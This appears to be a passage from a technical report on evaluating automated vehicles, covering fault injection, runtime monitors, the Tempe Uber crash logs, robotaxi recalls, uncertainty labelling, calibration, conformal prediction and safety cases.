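Apollo could use lidar to compensate for a misaligned camera, but could not use the camera to compensate for misaligned lidar. A camera fault could still matter when only the camera had the information, as with traffic light colors. When the image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction. When the image had a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. More than 60% of the violations also occurred when the researchers repeated the tests on a real vehicle. As with ScenicRules, the violation counts come from a search for failures and are not accident rates.

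Simulation alone also misses delays in the vehicle's own computer. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle would carry, using camera images from a simulator. When 1% of the frames were missing, a modular system completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres. With 10% missing, it completed 55%, but it succeeded in 94% of runs that only required following another vehicle.

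The testers also flipped bits in the computer's registers, which hold values during a calculation. Flips did the most harm during control and the least during perception. A later image may correct a perception error, but a wrong braking command goes straight to the brakes.

Yuan and Kurdahi contribute a language model that writes such tests, which they estimate cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. Its tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order of difficulty, but gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55% for overtaking with 10% of frames missing. The model's tests are therefore better for finding weak points than for measuring how serious they are.

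### Measuring detection and reaction

Suppose the truck detects its frozen camera after 0.4 seconds and begins to brake at 0.7 seconds, slowing by 2 metres per second squared. It needs another 4 seconds to stop. Had it done nothing, it would have reached the worker 5 seconds after the fault. The test report could include these (invented) results:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the fault to the alarm | 0.4 s |
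| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the harm that would follow without a response | 4.6 s |
| Time to minimal risk condition | Time from the fault to the stable state | 4.7 s |
| Missed faults | Share of injected faults with no alarm | 3 of 200, or 1.5% |
| False alarms | Alarms during fault-free driving | 2 in 50 hours |

The truck travels about 22 metres before it stops, 18 metres from the worker. An average warning time can be misleading because it excludes missed faults, which have no warning time. A monitor that detects only the slow, easy faults may therefore score very well, so the report should give the share of missed faults alongside the average.

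### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar scene does not trigger an error code the way a broken camera often does. Developers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it drives and raises an alarm when its behaviour may become unsafe.

One kind of monitor uses reconstruction error. SelfOracle, which Naziri and Stocco used for comparison, has an autoencoder that learns to compress and rebuild camera images from normal driving. (The sparse autoencoders described earlier rebuild a network's activations instead.) For an image of n pixel values, the error is:

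$$e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here x_i is a value in the original image and x̂_i the rebuilt value. The autoencoder was not trained on smoke, so it should rebuild a smoky road badly. The developer sets an alarm threshold that few ordinary images exceed. But the error measures how unfamiliar the pixels are, not how dangerous the scene is. A harmless hot-air balloon may set off the alarm, while a raised palm occupies so few pixels that it hardly changes the average error.

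SelfOracle is a black-box monitor because it needs only camera images. A white-box monitor can use the driving network's internal features, for example by calculating each new frame's embedding distance while the truck drives. ThirdEye, another white-box monitor, uses maps of the network's attention and could raise an alarm when the network gives more weight to the sky than to the road. Like log mining, such monitors can miss a hand signal that the network barely represents.

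Forecasting monitors calculate where the vehicle and the objects around it will be in the next few seconds, and raise an alarm if their paths come too close. They can do this even when the scene looks ordinary. However, the calculation needs the positions of the other objects, so a forecast made on the road cannot include a worker whom the perception system has missed.

### Forecasting misbehaviour in simulation

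Naziri and Stocco tested forecasting in December 2025 with a program called Foresee. It works on finished simulations, not in a moving car, and looks for near misses that a small change could turn into a collision:

1. It finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the tested car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If not, it slightly changes the car's speed and rate of turn and checks whether they would then come within 2 metres.
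3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest.
4. It makes four altered versions of each clip, by replacing a nearby vehicle with another model or changing its steering, and runs them.

The researchers used 120 routes in the CARLA simulator and two end-to-end models from the CCTest comparison, InterFuser and Transfuser. They removed routes on which a model had already failed, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. They then compared Foresee with SelfOracle and with a random choice of moments, in 34,416 simulations altogether. With 10-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions were:

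| How the program chose the moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and found them 1.42 times as fast. Compared with random choice, it found 129% more collisions and was 2.49 times as fast. Most of the advantage came from InterFuser. For Transfuser, the difference from random choice was very small by the researchers' statistical measure. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SelfOracle because the researchers could not train it on the driving models' original data.

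Foresee is an efficient search tool. It found 14.6 collisions per hour of computing, compared with 3.5 for an exhaustive search that altered every second of InterFuser's drives. But it found only 40% as many collisions as the exhaustive search, which found 233, and a safety monitor that missed 60% of dangerous moments would perform poorly. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable, because the program could give the nearest vehicle a random steering angle.

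The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which close encounters would become collisions, using distance, relative speed and time to collision. It detected 64% to 86% of the collisions in four of the five types of scenario, and 31% in the fifth. Only 12% to 41% of its collision predictions were correct. Collisions usually depended on a combination of conditions, not on one extreme value.

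### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms become a much bigger problem when danger is rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is abnormal, and a monitor detects 99% of abnormal frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million frames, there are 100 abnormal frames and 99 correct alarms. The other 999,900 frames produce 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is correct is:

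$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098$$

About 1% of the monitor's alarms are correct. At ten frames per second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a truck that braked each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Perfect detection would help little because it would add only one correct alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would make about half the alarms correct.

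A common remedy, called persistence, is to have the truck react only after the monitor flags several frames in a row. Suppose the rule requires three frames, 1 in 10,000 three-frame periods is abnormal throughout, and errors in successive frames are independent. The chance of three false flags in a row is then 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor detects 0.99³, or 97%, of the abnormal periods. About 99% of its alarms are therefore correct.

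Successive frames are rarely independent, though. If a low sun causes a false flag in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose a false flag is followed by another 90% of the time. The chance of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, and the share of correct alarms falls back to about 1.2%.

Persistence can therefore remove isolated flickers but not a sustained false alarm. It cannot help with a danger that the monitor misses in every frame, and it suppresses alarms about dangers that last only one or two frames. It also delays the remaining alarms. At ten frames per second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a truck at 90 km/h travels 5 metres in that time.

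### The Tempe crash in the car's own logs

Uber's test cars had a much longer wait, of one second, when they killed a pedestrian in 2018. On the night of 18 March, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

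| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
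| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |

The system reported no sensor failures and detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Evaluators need the classifications and predicted paths to find where the failure began, because a log of detections alone would have made perception look successful.

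Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but received no alert when it began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision while decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increasing that deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

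A car travelling at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. In theory, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left enough distance to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was too late to stop, though harder braking could still have reduced the impact speed below the actual 39 mph.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. However, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

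### Recent robotaxi failures

Manufacturers' recall filings with NHTSA also document causes, but they give the company's own account and lack the detailed logs that the NTSB obtained from Uber. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) after one of its cars crashed in Las Vegas. According to the defect description in *Recall 25E029000*, the Zoox car could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that slowly approached from the side and stopped, and could then be unable to avoid a crash.

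On 18 May 2026, in a case much like the truck's roadworks, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as putting too high a priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning failure and the second a perception failure, but the report does not identify which occurred in each of the seven events. An evaluator with the logs could check whether each car had recorded the lane as closed and, if so, which hazard it prioritised over the closure.

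Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. In November, The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reported another recall for driving in closed freeway lanes, which had no remedy ready, and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes. The new cases may have had different causes, so a developer who reruns only the scenes from May can't know whether the wider problem is fixed.

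### When stopping is dangerous

When a truck stops because of a fault, where it stops matters. If the truck's camera fails halfway across the solid line, an immediate stop leaves the truck in the oncoming lane. Suppose a van comes round a bend 60 metres away at 20 metres per second. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the van needs 20 + 50 = 70 metres to stop, so it hits the truck. If the other sensors still work, it may be safer for the truck to finish crossing slowly and stop beyond the cones. A tester who measured only the time to a minimal risk condition would give the immediate stop a better score, even though it is more dangerous.

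A robotaxi can also stop where emergency crews need to work. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). It drove into the scene, braked hard and stopped there (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026). A week before Zoox's software recall, the top US vehicle safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services.

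Testers should also continue the test after the vehicle has stopped. Another Zoox filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), reports that when a car had stopped next to a person lying on the ground, the software could in rare cases lose track of the person and drive off.

The draft standard *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, published by Beijing's market regulator, includes closed-track tests of minimal-risk manoeuvres for passenger cars. In one test, at least three cones block every lane of a straight road. The car must avoid hitting them and signal, while moving or after stopping, that it has reached the limits of its design.

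A separate test injects faults in the camera, radar, lidar, electronic controls and power supply, each with the car travelling at 30 and 60 km/h and an obstacle ahead. The car must stop without hitting anything and record the fault. If nobody is on board, it must do so with its own backup systems. The draft makes this test compulsory for driverless trials. A car also fails if it stops for no good reason in any of the draft's tests, which discourages developers from making the fault detection too sensitive.

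The fault test takes place on a straight road, so it does not show whether a car would choose a safe place to stop at a junction or halfway through a lane closure. The draft also requires only three successful runs of each test. Three successful runs rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for failure-free miles.

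## Labelling and checking uncertainty

An automated truck with no faults can still have poor evidence about a worker ahead. If its perception system reports a doubtful detection as fact, the planner cannot slow the truck in response to the doubt. An uncertainty label records how doubtful the detection is, so the planner can take that into account and an evaluator can check the label against what later happened.

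### Ambiguous evidence and limited knowledge

When a vehicle is 60 metres from roadworks at dusk, a worker's arm may cover only a few pixels of the camera image, so a wave and a raised palm look the same. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from ambiguous evidence aleatoric. More training images would help little, because people looking at the same pixels would disagree too. A better camera or a closer view would help.

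The worker might instead stand 15 metres away in good light and cross both forearms, a signal missing from the truck's training data. The image is clear, but the network has never learned what the signal means. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited knowledge, and training on examples of the signal would reduce it.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses Burton and Herd's scheme for identifying uncertainty in the world, in the observations and in the system that makes decisions. A pedestrian's next move is uncertain in the world, so that uncertainty affects a hand-written planner as much as a neural network. An engineer who attributes every unexpected event to the network may spend months retraining it for something that no driver could have predicted.

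### Labels on data, predictions and decisions

| Label on | Example at the roadworks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 of 11 annotators marked the gesture as a wave | Ask more annotators, or look at later frames from the same drive |
| A prediction | The network gives "wave" a probability of 0.64 | Count how often such predictions are right |
| A decision | The planner records a 2% risk of collision if it crosses | Simulate the crossing many times |

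Labels for annotator disagreement, model uncertainty and decision difficulty can differ for the same case. Eleven annotators may all recognise a worker's crossed forearms as "stop" while the network's probabilities are spread over three gestures. A decision can also be easy when the prediction is doubtful, for example when waiting ten seconds is safe whether or not the worker is waving.

Sometimes it is uncertain which action is right. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark, three annotators each listed the acceptable actions in a scene. They agreed less about road hazards, where staying in lane cautiously and steering around the hazard could both be reasonable. A dataset that stores one correct action per scene would count one of those reasonable actions as an error.

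### What a majority vote discards

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class. If 7 of 11 choose "wave" and 4 choose "palm", the soft label is 0.64 and 0.36. A majority vote gives only "wave", as it would if all 11 had agreed, so a network trained on majority labels learns to treat both disputed and unanimous images as certain.

Eleven votes give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 11 votes is about 35% to 85%, so a second group of annotators could easily have preferred "palm".

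In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected at least 11 votes for every object they labelled in four image datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, which were recorded from cars. Exact ties between classes were rare, at 30 of 65,711 boxes in KITTI and 42 of 69,478 in Cityscapes. Typical ties were between a car and a van, or a person and a rider.

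Missing labels were a much bigger problem, and soft labels cannot express doubt about objects that nobody marked. The researchers counted 63,348 objects in KITTI, 60% more than the 39,597 originally labelled. Many of the additions were tiny or lay in areas that the original annotators had deliberately skipped. However, 961 of the missing objects were at least 40 pixels high and had at least 80% of the votes, equal to 2.4% of the original total.

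The number of missing objects also depends on how much agreement the evaluator requires. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study of pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found 228 overlooked pedestrians when they required a probability of 0.5, but 97 at 0.8. Both counts leave out the skipped areas and very small boxes. The average confidence interval was 0.41 wide with 11 votes and 0.24 with about 48. Corrections that relied on cheap, low-quality labels introduced more errors than they removed.

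Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, combine disagreement with "can't tell" answers in one measure of ambiguity:

$$\alpha=1-\left(1-\frac{n_?}{n}\right)\cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n-n_?}-\frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here n is the number of answers to "Is this a human being?" and n_? is the number of people who could not tell. Eleven "yes" answers give a value of 0. Six "yes", two "no" and three "can't tell" give 1 − (8/11) × 0.5, or 0.64. If nobody can tell, the value is 1 by definition.

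The researchers then removed people with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more, calculated from estimated votes rather than new ones, from a detector's training data. The detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, especially those who were largely hidden. Deleting ambiguous examples is therefore risky for a truck that drives through roadworks, where barriers can partly hide workers.

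Annotators can also disagree because one of them made a mistake, even when the image is clear. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a pedestrian and a bicycle that four of five annotators labelled correctly, while the fifth apparently swapped the two. Both get a soft label of 80% to 20%, although neither image was hard to read, so the majority vote is the better label here. An evaluator can spot the swap from the individual votes, but not from the percentages alone.

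### Predicted variance and ensembles

A network can estimate its own doubt by predicting two numbers, a value μ and a variance σ². Developers can train both with this loss, where y is the true value:

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

A large variance reduces the first term's penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the second term. The network therefore does best when it predicts a large variance only where its errors tend to be large.

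This captures ambiguous evidence better than limited knowledge, because the network has learned nothing about its errors in scenes unlike its training data. For those scenes, developers can use an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies like the ones used to search driving logs. They add the average variance of the M copies to the variance between the copies' predictions:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

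Suppose five networks predict how far away an oncoming van will be in two seconds (the numbers are invented):

| Scene | Predictions (m) | Average variance | Variance between networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van may or may not turn off | 24, 25, 25, 25, 26 | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| The van tows an unfamiliar machine | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

In the first scene, all the networks predict a large error in their forecasts of the van's movement. In the second, each network predicts a small error, but their forecasts differ, which shows that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. The planner needs a wider margin in the first scene, and the developer should collect more examples of the second. Forecasts that are close together can still be wrong if all the networks learned the same mistake.

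### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of predictions with that score that are right. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects as pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.90, and 820 of them are pedestrians. Its accuracy on these objects is 0.82, so its confidence is 0.08 too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

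$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, with each group b weighted by its share of all predictions, n_b/N. If a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians at 0.90 confidence and 820 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.08 in that group. If it also reports 1,000 at 0.60 and 680 are correct, it is underconfident by 0.08 in the second group. The ECE is 0.08, although the average confidence and the overall accuracy are both 0.75.

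A detector can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be dangerously overconfident about one group. Suppose it makes 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.90. Of these, 900 are of people standing upright, with 855 correct, and 100 are of crouching workers, with 45 correct. Overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, but accuracy for crouching workers is only 45%. ECE also leaves out pedestrians the detector missed altogether, because they have no confidence score.

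Small gaps between predicted and observed rates matter more when the event is a collision. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that estimates the risk of its own simulated driving. When it estimated a 98% chance of avoiding a collision over the next three seconds, it avoided one 92% of the time. The gap is only 6 percentage points, but collisions were four times as frequent as predicted.

Detectors' confidence can also differ from human doubt. Penquitt and colleagues compared the two in a 2026 study of everyday photographs. Even for objects that six detectors had located correctly, 25% to 75% of the predicted probability, depending on the detector, would have had to move to other classes to match the soft labels. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers converted the detectors' scores into probabilities.

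### Conformal prediction

Calibration measures how far confidence scores are from the truth. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around new predictions:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose a score that is higher for worse predictions. For a pedestrian's predicted position, the score could be the distance from the true position.
2. Calculate the score for n calibration cases that the developer did not use in training.
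3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose an error target α. The cutoff is the score in position k:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

4. For each new prediction, keep every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

With 999 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 1.8 metres, the system draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. The circle should contain the pedestrian in at least 90% of new cases.

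This works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 900 of those places are at or below the cutoff. It works even with a poor network, but the circles are larger.

The same steps work for gestures, with 1 minus the probability of the true gesture as the score. If the cutoff is 0.7 and the network gives "wave" 0.55, "palm" 0.40 and "neither" 0.05, the system keeps every gesture with a probability of at least 0.3, which gives the set {wave, palm}. The truck should then wait, because one of the two gestures forbids crossing. *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) extends the idea to sets of plausible routes. Its possible uses include shipment logistics.

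The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Consecutive frames from one drive break this condition because they are nearly identical. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) avoids the problem by treating a whole driving session as one case.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but a truck uses only one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore raises the cutoff's position by √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of calibration cases and β is the accepted chance of collecting a set that puts the cutoff too low. With 999 cases and β of 5%, this adds 3.9 percentage points and moves the cutoff from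 the 900th score to about the 938th.

Very low error targets need a lot of data. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list, so the margin becomes infinite.

### Rare groups and changed conditions

A 90% average can hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. Suppose a truck meets 10,000 roadworks, 200 of them with a hand signal. The system's prediction sets contain the correct answer in 8,918 of the 9,800 ordinary cases (91%) but in only 82 of the 200 with a signal (41%). In total, they contain it in 9,000 of the 10,000 cases, so the system meets its 90% target.

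The usual remedy is a separate cutoff for each group. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested it on a safety monitor in the CARLA simulator. The monitor gives a vision-language model a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asks whether the path is safe. The researchers used two models, and set a target of catching 90% of the paths that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds:

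| Method | Dangerous paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| One cutoff for safe and dangerous paths | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate cutoffs | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

All the calibrated versions in the table also give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one, and take their score from a linear probe on the model's activations. Without the probe, the method flagged at least 95.6% of safe paths. The activations therefore contained useful information about danger that was missing from the model's answers, and a black-box monitor could not have used it.

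False alarms are still a serious obstacle. Only a quarter of the Qwen version's alarms were correct, even though about 16% of the test images showed dangerous paths. If 1 path in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1 alarm in 5,000 would be correct. Marques and colleagues also acknowledge that frames from the same drive are correlated and that the test scenarios differed from the calibration ones, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply.

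Faults can also create rare groups. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) simulated 33,300 manoeuvres by a vehicle whose steering and wheel motors were healthy, weakened or broken. They predicted how far the vehicle would stray from its path, and calibrated those predictions separately for different groups of conditions because a guarantee that holds on average may fail for a damaged vehicle.

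Chang and Ahmed's study suggests how much an uncertainty correction can vary between cities. For 300 recorded driving sessions, they compared the clearance a planner expected between its car and other road users with the clearance that the recorded traffic would have left. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a correction to subtract from future estimates. With a 10% error target and one predicted future per scene, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A truck calibrated in Pittsburgh and sent to Singapore would subtract 2.55 metres less than local data called for. But each figure comes from only 50 sessions, and a few large errors produced the one for Singapore, so Chang and Ahmed do not use them to rank the cities.

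### From a doubtful pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose the truck's camera shows an upright shape at the kerb. The perception system gives "road sign" a probability of 0.55 and "pedestrian" 0.45. A pedestrian there would step into the road 30% of the time.

| Step | If the label survives | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sign 0.55, pedestrian 0.45 | It passes on only "sign" |
| Tracking | Both possibilities stay attached to the object | A new classification erases the history, as in the Tempe crash |
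| Prediction | 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5% chance that someone enters the lane | It passes on only the most likely movement |
| Planning | The risk raises the cost of keeping speed, so the truck slows | The planner has no input for probabilities |
| Control | Gentle braking | The brakes wait for a confirmed pedestrian |

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, and the truck would hit anyone who stepped out if it kept its speed, it should slow whenever the probability that someone steps out exceeds 0.1%. A pedestrian there steps out 30% of the time, so the truck should slow when the probability of "pedestrian" exceeds about 0.33%. A perception module that discards every class with a probability below 50% uses a threshold about 150 times too high for this purpose.

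An evaluator can use a counterfactual test to find where an uncertainty label is lost. The evaluator changes the pedestrian probability in the perception module's output from 0.45 to 0.05, leaves everything else alone, and reruns the later modules. If the path does not change, the evaluator compares the two runs module by module. The label was lost at the first module whose outputs are identical in both runs.

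Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, built a system that passes on doubt about another driver's intention, the driver's future path and the car's own position. It turns them into a probability of collision:

$$P=1-\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here d is the expected gap, σ is the combined uncertainty along the line between the vehicles, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 3 metres, P is 0.1% if σ is 1 metre and 6.7% if σ is 2 metres. The system yields when P exceeds 1%, so it yields only in the second case.

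Even this system ignores part of the label, because it plans only for the most likely intention. Suppose the other driver has a 0.79 probability of going straight, which carries a 0.5% risk of collision, and a 0.21 probability of turning, which carries a 60% risk. The total risk is about 13%, but the system considers only the 0.5% and treats the whole lane as safe. Xu and colleagues reject a weighted average because it can understate an unlikely but dangerous intention, but leaving that intention out understates it more. They expect the estimated position to become less certain when two intentions are about equally likely, which would make the car more cautious, but that gives little protection when one intention is clearly more likely.

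### Risk-aware rulebooks

A planner that receives these probabilities still has to compare paths that might break different rules. The rulebooks described earlier score a drive after it has happened. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapted them to planned paths. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ, which reduces the possible violations to one number, and a threshold γ for acceptable risk:

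$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\big(\rho(r_\tau)-\gamma,\ 0\big)$$

The symbol r_τ stands for the uncertain violation of the rule if the vehicle follows path τ. After this step, the ordinary priority order applies.

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, a pedestrian is more likely to cross, because pedestrians may think it is giving way. The rule against hitting pedestrians ranks first, and violations of it are measured by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping ranks second, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

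| Planned path | Chance that someone steps out | Violation if they do | Expected violation | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

The best path depends on the risk measure:

- Value at risk at 99.9% is the level that the violation stays at or below in 99.9% of cases. For the car that keeps going, this is zero, so with a threshold of zero that path wins.
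- With the expected violation and a threshold of zero, the car should brake hard or move sideways. It moves sideways only if the lane-keeping rule tolerates a metre.
- With the worst case and a threshold of 200, gentle braking wins. That threshold accepts hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h.

As the last case shows, a ranking can be consistent and still unacceptable. Wongpiromsarn argues that the method makes such choices explicit, which would help developers explain them to regulators.

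The assumed probabilities matter just as much. The example assumes that gentle braking prompts someone to cross in 90 of 10,000 encounters. If that number were below about 3, gentle braking would have a lower expected violation than keeping speed. The sideways path also looks safe partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. But in the real crash that inspired the example, a Tesla swerved around a fallen person and hit an oncoming car. An evaluator therefore needs a log of the probabilities, risk measures and thresholds as well as the chosen path.

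### Whether the labels improve driving

Xu and colleagues report the largest benefit. At a simulated junction without signals, their system had no collisions. A planner that treated its predictions as certain collided in 36% of runs, and one that built risk limits directly into its path calculation collided in 10%. Collision avoidance got worse when the researchers removed any one of the three kinds of uncertainty, which is good evidence that the labels themselves mattered. However, the simulated scene was simple and the physical tests used small robots.

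In open-loop tests reported in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), a planner that uses samples of possible futures had a collision rate of 0.96%, compared with 3.71% for the best competing method. The planner also predicted other vehicles' movements more accurately, so the improvement may come as much from better predictions as from the use of uncertainty.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical prediction models used with the same planner. Only one takes in the probabilities that an object is a car, a pedestrian or something else. On data with these probabilities, that model's best of five predicted paths was 0.63 metres from the true one over three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres for the other model. The researchers also found that it generalised better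 to complex closed-loop scenes. But they ran those scenes on nuPlan, whose data lacks class probabilities, so it is unclear how much the probabilities contributed to the better driving.

Chang and Ahmed found that their labels worked well on recorded drives but brought almost no benefit in closed loop. On the recorded drives, averaging the worst 10% of predicted futures, instead of using a single future, cut the necessary conformal correction from 1.43 to 0.03 metres. The share of paths that the method could certify as free of contact rose from 68.7% to 87.3%, and the stated clearance held in 96.7% of test sessions. They then used predicted clearance to overrule a planner in 50 simulated scenarios. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 metres, which could easily be chance, and the collision results did not change. This version omitted the conformal correction, so its guarantee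 did not apply.

A stronger test would run one planner on the same scenes with the correct uncertainty labels, with labels shuffled between scenes, and with every label set to the average. If all three versions have equally few collisions, the labels have only made the planner more cautious overall, which a lower speed limit could do more simply. If the correct labels prevent more collisions at the same average speed, the truck is slowing down in the right places.

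## Use in approving automated vehicles

Before the automated truck can go on sale, someone has to judge whether its test results show that it is safe. New UN and Chinese rules require manufacturers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How a test result enters a safety case

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the truck poses no unreasonable risk on these roads", and divides it into claims narrow enough to test. One of them might concern the roadworks (the results are invented):

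| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The truck stops when a road worker raises a palm |
| Argument | Perception recognises the palm in time, the planner gives it priority over crossing, and the brakes carry out the plan |
| Test results | The truck stopped in all 60 track runs. In 400 logged scenes, engineers changed the perceived gesture from a wave to a palm and reran the planner, which switched from crossing to waiting in 388 |
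| Remaining doubt | Every track run took place in daylight, and nobody has explained the other 12 scenes |

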